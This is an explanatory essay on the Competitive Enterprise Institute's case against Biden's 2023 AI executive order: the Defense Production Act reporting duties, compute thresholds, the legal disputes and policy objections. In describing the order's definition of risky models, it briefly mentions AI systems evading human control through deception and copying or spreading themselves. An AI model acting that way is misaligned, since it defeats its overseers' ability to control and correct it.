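# The Competitive Enterprise Institute's Case Against Biden's 2023 Executive Order on AI

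## What the order required and what CEI published about it

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". It required the developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their work to the US government and gave dozens of federal agencies tasks related to AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a Washington think tank that argues for free markets and limited government, attacked the order the next day as premature and possibly illegal.

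An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can announce the president's policy goals and direct officials and agencies to act, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in a commentary on a later AI order, but it cannot by itself override state AI laws. It can impose new duties on private companies only through a power that Congress has already granted. To require reports from AI developers, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct, fund and survey private industry for national defense.

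The order is long. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives its length as about 20,000 words, and the White House text fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The second section of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lays down eight principles for federal policy:

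- AI must be safe and secure.
- The country should promote responsible innovation, competition and collaboration.
- AI development should support American workers.
- AI policy must advance equity and civil rights.
- The government must protect people who use or buy AI products.
- It must also protect privacy and civil liberties.
- It should manage the risks of its own use of AI and hire people who understand the technology.
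- The United States should lead abroad, in safeguards as well as in technology.

The order assigned tasks based on these principles to a wide range of agencies. *The Biden Executive Order on AI*, by the antitrust lawyer Alden Abbott (2023), describes these tasks section by section. The Labor Department had to write best practices for employers whose workers AI might displace. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had to combat discrimination by automated tools in housing, and the Departments of Health and Agriculture had to promote fair outcomes where states use AI to administer public benefits. Every agency had to appoint a chief AI officer. The order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, so Biden could only encourage them to use their existing powers.

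Most of this work consisted of guidelines, studies and plans. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, had 270 days to produce guidelines for testing AI models. Some tasks pointed towards binding rules. Once the Department of Homeland Security had built AI risk guidance into its guidelines for critical infrastructure, White House officials were to coordinate steps to make suitable parts of them mandatory. Agencies that fund life-sciences research were to make it a condition of funding that researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a federal screening framework.

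### The reporting requirement in section 4.2

Section 4.2 was the part of the order that applied directly to AI companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model".

A model must meet every part of that term's definition. It must learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without people labelling the examples). It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples include helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically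 finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still meets the definition even if the version released to the public has safeguards.

A company covered by the requirement had to tell the government about its current and planned training work and the physical and digital protections for that work. It also had to report who owned and who possessed the model weights, and how it protected them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

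The company also had to report how the model performed in red-team tests, in which people look for flaws by trying to make a model fail or do harm, and what the company had done to fix any problems. The tests had to follow NIST's guidance. Until that guidance existed, the company had to hand over the results of any red-team tests it had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the model's potential to copy or spread itself.

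The reporting requirement obliged companies only to inform the government. It did not require them to obtain a licence, or to wait for official approval before training or releasing a model. It also did not require them to run red-team tests before NIST issued its guidance.

The order also required any company, organization or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, whether or not the owner trained models on it.

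A developer cannot be sure before training how dangerous a model will be, so the definition alone would have left many companies unsure whether it covered their models. The order told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions, in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until it did, interim thresholds applied. The main compute threshold was 10^26 operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). For models that learn mainly from biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. A computing cluster met the threshold if its machines were in a single data center, connected at over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second in training AI.

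The thresholds for models and clusters fit together, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose that a company owns a cluster exactly at the threshold and runs it at its theoretical peak. To reach the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable, it needs

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of the peak. At 40 percent of it, the same run would take about 29 days. A biological model would cross its own threshold after 1,000 seconds at peak, which is less than 17 minutes. A cluster a tenth of the size would escape the hardware duty altogether, yet about 116 days at peak would still carry a model past 10^26 operations, and its developer would then have to report the model.

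Section 4.2 also required the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models on their machines. Those rules were based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so the dispute over the DPA does not affect them.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

The Commerce Department gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also surveys the industries that supply the military. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The survey was the first use under the order of the DPA's power to gather information.

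Because the order called for information "on an ongoing basis", which a one-time survey could not provide, BIS published a proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. Every quarter, a company would email BIS to say whether it had passed a threshold or planned to do so within the next six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to complete an unfinished answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company that had once reported and then had nothing more to declare would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

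BIS kept the main compute threshold but changed several of the other conditions.

| | Interim conditions in the order (October 2023) | Proposed reporting rule (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations in training | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster: place | A single data center | No such condition |
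| Cluster: network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster: theoretical speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |

"Sparsity" is a hardware shortcut that skips zeros, which raises a chip's rated speed. Excluding sparsity from the calculation and requiring faster network links would have excluded some clusters. Dropping the single-site condition could have added others, because machines in several linked data centers could then count as one cluster.

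The proposal also went beyond the order. BIS listed four topics for its questions and presented all four as required by the order, but the order names only three of them: training activities, model weights and red-team results. The fourth was "other information" on safety, reliability or risks to national security. Under the draft rule, the questions also "may not be limited to" these four topics.

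By BIS's estimates, the burden was small. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and noted that the compute threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It expected the work to take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. BIS expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced, though it could raise the thresholds to limit that growth. The DPA would require BIS to keep the answers confidential unless the president decided that secrecy harmed the national defense.

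The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, raised a modest objection to the frequency of the reports. On 11 October, the last day for comments, it said the department had not justified quarterly reports and should ask for them once a year.

BIS appears never to have finalized the rule. On 20 January 2025, little more than three months after the comment period ended, President Donald Trump revoked the order that the rule was meant to carry out. The quarterly reporting system therefore seems never to have taken effect, and the January 2024 survey is the only time BIS is known to have collected information from AI developers under section 4.2.

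### CEI and its texts on the order

CEI dates from 1984. It publishes studies, lobbies members of Congress, files comments on proposed regulations and goes to court against rules it considers unlawful. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Achievement Report 2025* (2026), its money comes from individuals, charitable foundations and businesses, and it takes no government grants or contracts. CEI reports raising $13.15 million in contributions in the 2025 fiscal year and spending $9.6 million. The financial summary gives one total for all three kinds of donor, so it does not show how much came from companies with a stake in AI regulation.

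CEI's staff responded to the order quickly:

- 31 October 2023, Forbes. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Biden's New AI Executive Order Is Regulation Run Amok*, by James Broughel, then a senior fellow there, is the fullest early statement of the case. It takes in the reporting requirement, the compute threshold and the use of the DPA. Broughel gives the order's length as more than 100 pages, which probably reflects a looser layout than that of the Federal Register. The news outlet Newsmax picked the article up, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *AI Not Science Fiction and Can Wreck Our Lives* passes on its quotation of Broughel calling the order "the biggest policy mistake of my lifetime".
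- By 3 November 2023, a statement. Abbott quotes a further passage from Broughel, which likens the order to the government's rushed rules on ethanol fuel.
- 9 November 2023, National Review. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Biden Order on Artificial Intelligence Puts Too Much Faith in Regulators* is by Jessica Melugin, who directs CEI's technology center. Melugin doubts that regulators can know enough to steer a fast-moving technology, and adds a constitutional objection about the role of Congress.
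- 5 December 2023, a comment to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Broughel wrote the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *OMB Proposed Memorandum on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) in response to OMB's draft rules for the government's own use of AI.

The comment to OMB differs from the press articles in tone and subject. Broughel credits the draft with some steps towards responsible use of AI in government, then proposes a ten-step method for improving it. The method compares the lives a policy saves with the deaths it may cause, since he reasons that money spent on compliance can't be spent on other things that keep people alive. He does not mention the order, although OMB was carrying out one of the order's instructions, and he says nothing about reports from AI developers. The comment is a technical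 submission on risk analysis and adds little to CEI's case against the order.

CEI appears to have published little about the order after that. The AI chapter of its January 2025 agenda for the new Congress, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), recommends three works for further reading. Only Melugin's article, by then 14 months old, is about the order. The others are a framework for governing AI that Broughel published on 19 October 2023, eleven days before the order, and his June 2024 Forbes column on SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. There is no sign that CEI commented on the proposed reporting rule, which is a little surprising because it routinely files such comments.

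CEI published most of its work on the order in the last months of 2023. Broughel and Melugin wrote before BIS sent out its survey, and almost a year before BIS published any estimate of how many companies would have to report or how many hours it would take them.

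## Whether the Defense Production Act allowed the reporting requirement

CEI sketched a legal case against the reporting requirement and left other critics to fill it in. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's Forbes article, Broughel wrote that the order's demands for data "may be illegal". Together with a point that Melugin made nine days later in National Review, the reasoning comes to this:

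1. Congress passed the DPA in 1950 to help the government influence private production in wartime.
2. Biden used it to obtain proprietary data from technology companies, not to get goods made.
3. Congress had discussed AI but had not passed a law to regulate it.

Broughel held a Republican president to the same standard, writing that Donald Trump was already "stretching the intent of the law" when he used the DPA to buy ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic.

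Melugin's article for the Competitive Enterprise Institute adds two objections. One is based on Article I of the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to make laws. The other is based on the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's principle that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political importance. Melugin applies the Article I objection to the whole order, including the reports, and the major questions doctrine to the binding rules that agencies would write later.

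Other free-market critics argued the case at length. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission who now works at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, testified at a House hearing on 21 March 2024. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the DPA could not support section 4.2 because the law is meant to spur production, it cannot be used to bypass Congress, and there was no emergency. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, examined the Act's definitions and past uses. Thomas Kimbrell and James Czerniawski, of the advocacy network Americans for Prosperity, made a more political version of the case in *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn’t intelligent*, published in The Hill.

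### What the Act lets a president do

Three parts of the DPA are still in force. Title I lets the president require companies to fill government orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III lets the government fund new capacity through loans, loan guarantees and purchases. In September 2023, for example, the Defense Department made a $90 million agreement to expand lithium mining, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. Title VII contains the definitions and several general powers. The original Act also let the government seize property and control prices and wages, but those powers ended in 1953.

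BIS relied on section 705, in Title VII of U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950). The section allows the president to obtain information from "any person", require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, as far as is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of American industry's ability "to support the national defense".

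Before the government can demand information under the Act, a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. Anyone who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

Kimbrell and Czerniawski called the provision behind the order "rarely used but very coercive". "Coercive" is fair because the penalties include prison, but "rarely used" is wrong if they meant section 705, which BIS regularly uses for what it calls industrial base assessments. BIS has standing clearance from the White House budget office to run these surveys. It said in the Federal Register that the military services, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA are among the bodies that request them. Most of the surveys cover employment, supply chains,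 finances, production and research.

### Whether the Act needs a war or an emergency

Nearly all the criticism includes the claim that the DPA is for wartime, or at least for emergencies. Chilson argued that AI had developed gradually since the neural networks of the 1970s, that the United States was well ahead, and that the order neither named an emergency nor specified when it would end. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, said that the new powers had "no logical sunset", according to the transcript in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024).

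The Act's wording weighs against the argument that its powers apply only in emergencies. Its statement of policy tells the agencies that buy for national defense to "continuously assess" whether industry can meet their needs "under both peacetime and emergency conditions". It defines the domestic industrial base as the sources that supply defense needs, or could reasonably be expected to, in "peacetime, national emergency, or war". Congress wrote emergencies into the Act where it wanted them to matter, and Section 705 has no emergency condition. Title III, by contrast, requires the president to make a list of findings before the government guarantees a loan, except during a declared national emergency. That exception would make no sense if he could use the power only in emergencies.

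Congress has also greatly broadened the law's definition of "national defense" since the Korean War. According to Mehra, the term at first covered only military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, disaster preparation in 1994, and the protection of critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The current definition also includes homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity".

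These additions particularly weaken Broughel's complaint about the ventilators. Mehra, who agrees with CEI about the AI order, treats the ventilator orders as a proper use of the Act because public health in a pandemic had become part of national defense. Mehra's brief objects instead to Trump's order to keep meat-processing plants open and to two of Biden's actions, on planning for future pandemics and on the baby formula shortage. CEI therefore reads the DPA more narrowly than a critic who thinks Biden violated it, and its reading is hard to reconcile with the amendments.

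### Whether a production law can be used to collect data

At the hearing Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked what goods the order directed companies to produce. Chilson answered that it directed them to produce "documents" full of sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information. Burchett then asked whether anyone had used the DPA before to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. Neither Chilson nor Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, knew of an earlier case.

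The government had used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to collect information from companies many times before. Chilson's own written testimony mentions the industrial base assessments. Discourse Magazine's *A New Executive Order Establishes Some Guideposts for AI Strategy* (2023), published four days after Biden signed the order, gives a closer parallel. In 2012 the Obama administration used the same power to make telecommunications companies report their use of foreign hardware, as part of an effort to combat cyberespionage. Congress had since renewed the law twice, which the article takes as approval of such uses. That inference is a little generous, since Congress can renew a long statute without having one survey in mind. But the 2012 survey shows that the government had used the DPA to collect security information from private companies without ordering goods from them.

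Critics made a better objection when they accepted that section 705 is about information and questioned what the information was for. Chilson pointed out that assessments usually help the government decide where to spend Title III money, whereas section 4.2 would add no capacity and might discourage companies from building large models. Mehra argued that the president's discretion under section 705 extends only to administering the Act, so the reports must serve the Act's purposes. The brief's test comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court case about an order President Clinton issued under a procurement law. Mehra read the case as requiring a clear "nexus", or connection, between a presidential order and the purposes of the statute behind it, so a general benefit to the country would not be enough.

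The order itself did little to show such a connection. It cited the DPA as a whole, without naming a section, and spoke of ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation sought an explanation from the administration of its authority to use the law in this way. BIS supplied a detailed one in the proposed reporting rule of September 2024, more than seven months after it had sent out its mandatory survey. It gave four reasons for wanting the information:

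- Military suppliers will need these models to remain competitive, so the government must know who is building them and whether it should stimulate development.
- Unreliable models could cause fatal accidents in military use, so it must know how companies train and test them.
- An enemy could disable or manipulate a poorly protected model, so it must know how secure they are.
- Foreign adversaries or terrorists could use the models to make weapons, so it must know what dangerous abilities developers have found and whether the defense industry needs investment to counter them.

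Each reason relates to a decision about the defense industry, which is roughly what Mehra's test requires. The Act's definitions also support the government's case, since homeland security includes preventing terrorist attacks and critical infrastructure can be "physical or cyber-based". Critics repeatedly supported the government's point as well. Mace told the hearing that losing the lead in AI to China could be catastrophic for military preparedness. If so, it is hard to argue, as the National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* does, that AI has an "incredibly limited provable nexus" with national defense.

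Mehra objected that the order rested on vague worries about ethics, transparency and algorithmic bias. Those worries come mostly from the order's opening sections, which introduce the whole document, including the parts on housing, work and health care. They are a poor guide to section 4.2, whose definition centers on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Discourse Magazine read the reporting requirement more narrowly. It noted that Biden had given the job to BIS, a national security agency, and thought the answers unlikely to reach consumer regulators soon. It still had reservations about privacy and chilling effects on the industry, and would have preferred a survey focused more on how AI spreads through the economy than on research. But it concluded that the use of the DPA was "not absurd, unprecedented or an abuse of power".

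The government's case was stronger for some items than for others. Questions about training plans and computing clusters are close to an ordinary industrial survey, and questions about the protection of model weights resemble the telecommunications survey of 2012. The request for red-team results is harder to defend. The Bureau of Industry and Security's examples of military AI were existing systems for piloting aircraft, cleaning up sensor signals and detecting cyberattacks, and it could say only that dual-use foundation models "could" improve such products. Its public announcement also called the information "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", which sounds more like regulating a product than surveying an industry.

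Twenty state attorneys general read the order as requiring companies to carry out tests under federal rules as well as report the results. Section 705 covers information, reports, records, inspections and testimony, but it does not mention ordering a company to run new tests. The government would have had a much weaker legal case for using the reporting requirement to force companies to test their models than for asking for results they already had. BIS's proposed rule asked for results and did not itself order any tests.

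Chilson also complained that the order reached companies with no government contract. Section 705 applies to "any person", which seems to include them, but the Act defines a "domestic source", the kind of company that makes up the industrial base, partly by the work it does "under a contract with the United States". A company that had never sold to the government could have argued that it was therefore not part of the industry BIS was entitled to study. BIS would probably have answered that the definition also covers companies that could be expected to supply defense needs.

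### Congress's silence and the March 2024 hearing

Three of the four witnesses on 21 March opposed the use of the DPA, and Mace called it "quite frankly, illegal". She cited the attorneys general, whose letter to the Commerce Department, led by Utah Attorney General Sean Reyes, argued that the administration could not bypass Congress. Thierer quoted the letter's complaint that the order was about regulating technological development and "not about encouraging the production of anything".

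The order's defenders at the hearing said little about the statute. Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, argued that when one branch fails to act on something urgent, the president has an obligation to step in. He said Congress had passed only 31 laws in that session, half of them to name post offices. Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the charge of overreach "absurd" and spoke about discrimination and privacy. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, said that Biden had used the DPA because Congress had not acted and that legislation would remove the problem.

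Connolly's argument is legally weak. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, correctly replied that slowness in Congress "does not give the President the right to legislate for us". In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel mills even though the country was at war in Korea.

The same silence doesn't support the critics either. Chilson cited a count of 78 active AI bills in Congress as evidence that Biden had acted without waiting for the legislature, but a pending bill does not suspend existing law. If section 705 covers surveys of the AI industry, the president needed no new AI law to conduct one, and the number of pending bills has no bearing on whether it does.

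### Article I and the major questions doctrine

Melugin's Article I objection likewise succeeds only if the statutory argument does. Article I gives Congress the power to make laws, but Congress passed the DPA, and a president who collects information within the terms of section 705 is carrying out that law. Melugin quoted an Atlantic Council analyst, Maia Hamin, who had welcomed the order as a possible route to testing powerful models before release "without needing to wait on congressional action". The order did not make such testing compulsory, which would have required more authority than section 705 provides.

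The major questions doctrine is a more serious threat, because it can defeat a rule that a statute's text seems to allow. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which Melugin cited, the Supreme Court refused to read a little-used part of the Clean Air Act as permission to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. Courts applying the doctrine consider the history, breadth, and economic and political significance of the power an agency asserts. If these are extraordinary, the agency must point to clear authorization rather than just a plausible reading of the statute.

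The reporting requirement's economic significance looks small. Melugin compared the order with Biden's vaccine mandate and student loan forgiveness, both of which the Court blocked. The vaccine-or-test rule applied to businesses with more than 100 employees, and the loan plan would have cancelled hundreds of billions of dollars of debt. BIS expected its rule to take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $2.5 million a year at an assumed $500 an hour, or $25 million if BIS had underestimated the work tenfold. The Court also decided those two cases on what the statutes allowed, so they don't support Melugin's suggestion that it had found such actions unconstitutional.

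Mehra conceded that no cost figures were available but expected large indirect costs if compliance delayed new products. To show political significance, the brief cited the 694 AI bills introduced in 45 states in 2024. Those bills are good evidence that AI regulation as a whole is a major question, but it is less clear that a confidential survey of a few companies is one. The critics' best point here was that the order offered "no limiting principle", as Chilson told the hearing. If a technology's importance to defense justifies open-ended reports about its safety, a president could demand them from many other industries.

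The national security rationale would have helped the government in court. Mehra noted that judges defer more to presidents in that field, as the Supreme Court did in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), which upheld Trump's restrictions on entry from several countries. According to the brief, courts would probably show similar deference to a new Trump order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities, if its purpose was to guard against foreign adversaries. Such an order would need a real connection to defense, based on specific threats and tangible defense needs. This is a large concession, because it means that some compulsory reporting by AI developers could be lawful under the DPA, and that much of the dispute is about how Biden justified his version and how far it went.

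Several critics also wanted Congress to rewrite the law. Schmidt and Kimbrell (2024), in *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act*, complained to a House subcommittee that the Act lacks checks and balances. The National Taxpayers Union asked for narrower definitions, and Kimbrell and Czerniawski suggested letting the Act lapse if Congress did not reform it. One can believe both that a law is too broad and that a president has exceeded it, but the demand for tighter definitions fits poorly with the claim that the existing ones plainly ruled out the order.

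### Withdrawal or annual reports

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked BIS on 7 October to withdraw the proposed reporting rule. The foundation argued that AI was not an emergency, that the reporting would be indefinite, and that the government should work with companies voluntarily.

Four days later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce made much milder objections. Its members thought BIS had underestimated the work, because each report would involve engineers, testing teams, lawyers and the staff who forecast customers' demand for computing. The Chamber asked for annual reports, clearer instructions on matters such as whether a company would have to report the same cluster every quarter, and an exemption from freedom-of-information requests. It did not challenge BIS's authority under the DPA, which suggests that it thought the reports were tolerable. This is only weak evidence that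 it thought the rule lawful, because businesses may have practical reasons to avoid a legal dispute with a regulator.

Supporters of the rule disagreed about its purpose. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* argued that the reports would help BIS judge whether innovation was "matching America's military needs", a purpose that fits the DPA well. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended adding a voluntary channel for reports from companies' employees and outside groups. That might have made the system more useful for safety, but it would have looked less like an industrial survey.

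No court appears to have ruled on whether the DPA authorized section 4.2. Only the few companies that received the January 2024 survey had an obvious reason to sue, and none is known to have done so. There also seems to have been no final rule for a court to review. Mehra's January 2025 brief could still only predict how judges would respond.

The order remains a precedent in practice, if not in law. Rozenshtein (2026) discussed it in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, first published by Lawfare, when the Defense Secretary threatened to use the DPA against the AI developer Anthropic. He argued that Biden's use of the Act makes it harder for a company to say that the DPA does not cover AI at all. But Biden used the Act to gather information, and it does not follow that a president may use Title I to compel a company to supply its technology.

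## Whether the order was too broad and came too early

CEI's policy objections would matter even if a court had upheld the order's legal basis. Broughel and Melugin made six, which vary a good deal in quality.

### Rules before the problem was understood

Broughel mainly objected to the order's timing. In his Forbes article for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, he wrote that the order suffered from a "Ready! Fire! Aim!" mentality and imposed "overly prescriptive regulations" before anyone had assessed the problem. In the statement Abbott quotes, he compared it with the government's ethanol fuel mandates. He argued that Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency had rushed out those mandates, and that they raised food prices around the world without cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

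The comparison with ethanol mandates does not fit most of the order. Those mandates obliged fuel companies to sell a particular product, whereas most of the order's deadlines required officials to produce advice or information. Cameron Kerry, writing for Brookings, described a "full mobilization of the federal government", with less than a year to develop guidelines, propose regulations or compile reports. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government. Even section 4, on safety and security, bound companies directly in only a few places (Federal Register, 2023).

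| Effect | Examples from sections 4.1 to 4.3 |
|---|---|
| Duties on companies | Reports on dual-use foundation models and on large computing clusters |
| Rules for agencies to propose or pursue | Reports by cloud companies on foreign customers; mandatory AI guidelines for critical infrastructure |
| Guidance | NIST guidelines for red-team tests; a Treasury report on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks |
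| Studies and trials | Yearly assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure; pilot projects using AI to find flaws in government software |
| Requests | Independent regulators "encouraged" to contribute to the assessments and to consider making guidance mandatory |

The provision on critical infrastructure fits Broughel's complaint better than the reporting requirement. Agencies had 90 days to assess the risks in their sectors, and the Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to add AI guidance to its safety guidelines. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps to make "appropriate portions" of those guidelines mandatory. If everyone had used all the time allowed, the last deadline would have been 23 December 2024. Biden therefore told agencies to work towards mandates before they had finished their first assessment, although "appropriate" left them free to mandate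 very little.

International Policy Digest's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Will Actually Decrease Regulation in the Long Run* defended this provision as targeted and proportionate, because nine agencies had assessed the risks before anyone drafted rules. Other critics thought the order was too weak. An article in DC Journal called its lack of enforcement "a dangerous mistake".

### Model weights and test results

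Broughel wrote that developers had to give the government information on "model training, parameter weights, and safety testing". A reader could easily conclude that companies had to hand over the weights themselves, which would give the government a working copy of the model. The only information the order required about the weights was who owned and possessed them and how the company protected them. Broughel's wording is loose rather than plainly false, since who owns the weights is information about them, but it makes the requirement sound much more intrusive than it was.

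Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, another free-market critic, described the clause more accurately the next day. *Biden’s AI Executive Order Sees Dangers Around Every Virtual Corner* (Stout, 2023) referred to reports on "efforts to secure the weights". But Stout also feared that the order could classify ordinary software as dual-use and deter a developer working in a garage. That fear is hard to reconcile with the order's definition, which required both tens of billions of parameters and dangerous abilities.

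The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) noted that many people in several countries may contribute to an open-source model, so it can be unclear who "owns" or "possesses" it. The center asked BIS to adapt its proposed reporting requirements for such projects.

Broughel objected to making companies share test results because he thought they might test less if the government would see what they found. The order's wording gives this some support. Until NIST issued its guidance, a company had to report any red-team tests it had conducted on the listed dangers, so a company that had not tested for a danger had nothing to report about it. A cautious legal department might have seen this as a reason to test less.

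However, no approval depended on the results, the DPA generally kept them confidential, and developers have their own reasons to find out whether their products are dangerous. Broughel gave no example of a company cutting back its tests. In Reason's *Biden Issues 'A.I. Red Tape Wishlist'*, Ronald Bailey pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Meta had been red-teaming their models "all along". Bailey used this to argue that the requirement was unnecessary, but it also suggests that their testing did not depend on keeping the results from the government.

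Broughel also expected paperwork to take time away from improving models. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software companies, raised a milder form of that concern. It supported the aims of section 4.2 but said quarterly reports would impose "significant operational burdens".

Bailey went further and feared that the tests would come to resemble the slow approval process for new drugs, and that smaller competitors would be unable to afford compliance. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2023), an advocacy group, likewise argued that turning private safety tests into formal government reviews would entrench large companies. The GW Regulatory Studies Center added that established companies had helped shape the rules while newer ones had no part in it.

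Section 4.2 posed little of this danger at first. BIS expected at most 15 companies to meet the thresholds, and a start-up that could afford 10^26 operations of training could probably afford the reports too. The danger would have grown if training had become cheaper while the compute threshold stayed the same.

### Computing power as a measure of risk

Broughel objected that the order "simply assumes" that computing power and the number of parameters are the right way "to begin assessing risk". He was right that section 4.2 gave no evidence for this assumption. The section also did not explain the choice of 10^26 operations as a threshold.

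There is a reasonable case for using compute. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls training compute "a useful proxy" for a model's capabilities, citing the link between compute and scores on standard tests. A company can also estimate compute before training begins, but it can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model to test. A government that wants notice of planned training runs therefore needs a measure that can be estimated in advance.

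The Center for Data Innovation nevertheless called compute "a poor measure of AI model risk". A model trained with a great deal of computing power may be harmless, while a smaller one that performs better may be dangerous. The center wanted BIS to set thresholds by performance, in line with draft guidelines from the government's AI Safety Institute. Thierer (2024), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, similarly urged Congress, as a general rule, to regulate what AI systems do rather than what goes into them.

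*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains why compute is only loosely linked to capability. Better data, training methods and designs can make a model more capable without additional compute, and efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. But it also says that compute thresholds may be most useful as an initial filter for models that need closer evaluation. Section 4.2 used compute in roughly this way, since passing the threshold triggered a report that covered the model's performance in tests. Broughel's phrase "to begin assessing risk" describes the same limited role, so his objection is weaker than it first appears.

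Epoch AI's estimates suggest that no publicly known model passed the order's threshold of 10^26 operations while the order was in force. The first to pass it was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order.

CEI could fairly call the reporting requirement premature. A defender could answer that early reporting is a small burden when few companies qualify, and gives officials time to learn. The requirement also covered planned and ongoing training, and developers usually release a model some time after training it, so some were probably working on reportable models before January 2025.

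The number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations then began to grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted two publicly available models above that level in April 2025, and about 30 above 10^25, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The paper forecast 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 45 to 148. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, or about 10 with slower growth and about 80 with faster growth. Its central projection for the start of 2030 was more than 200.

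On these projections, an unchanged threshold would have gone from covering no public models to dozens within about two years. Epoch AI concluded that regulators using such a threshold would have to handle many models or keep raising the threshold. The order allowed for this problem by telling the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions regularly. But raising the threshold would not have helped with small, efficient models that are dangerous. Broughel's doubts are more convincing as a warning against a permanent compute threshold than as a reason to reject an interim one. A June 2026 presidential order instead leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", within a voluntary framework.

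### Watermarks and deepfakes

The order asked officials to develop guidance on watermarking, which embeds information in AI-made text, pictures or sound to show where it came from. Broughel compared this to "using a band-aid on a bone fracture", because skilled deceivers can remove a watermark or make convincing fakes without one. Bailey agreed that scammers would ignore watermarks and noted that OpenAI and Google were already adding them.

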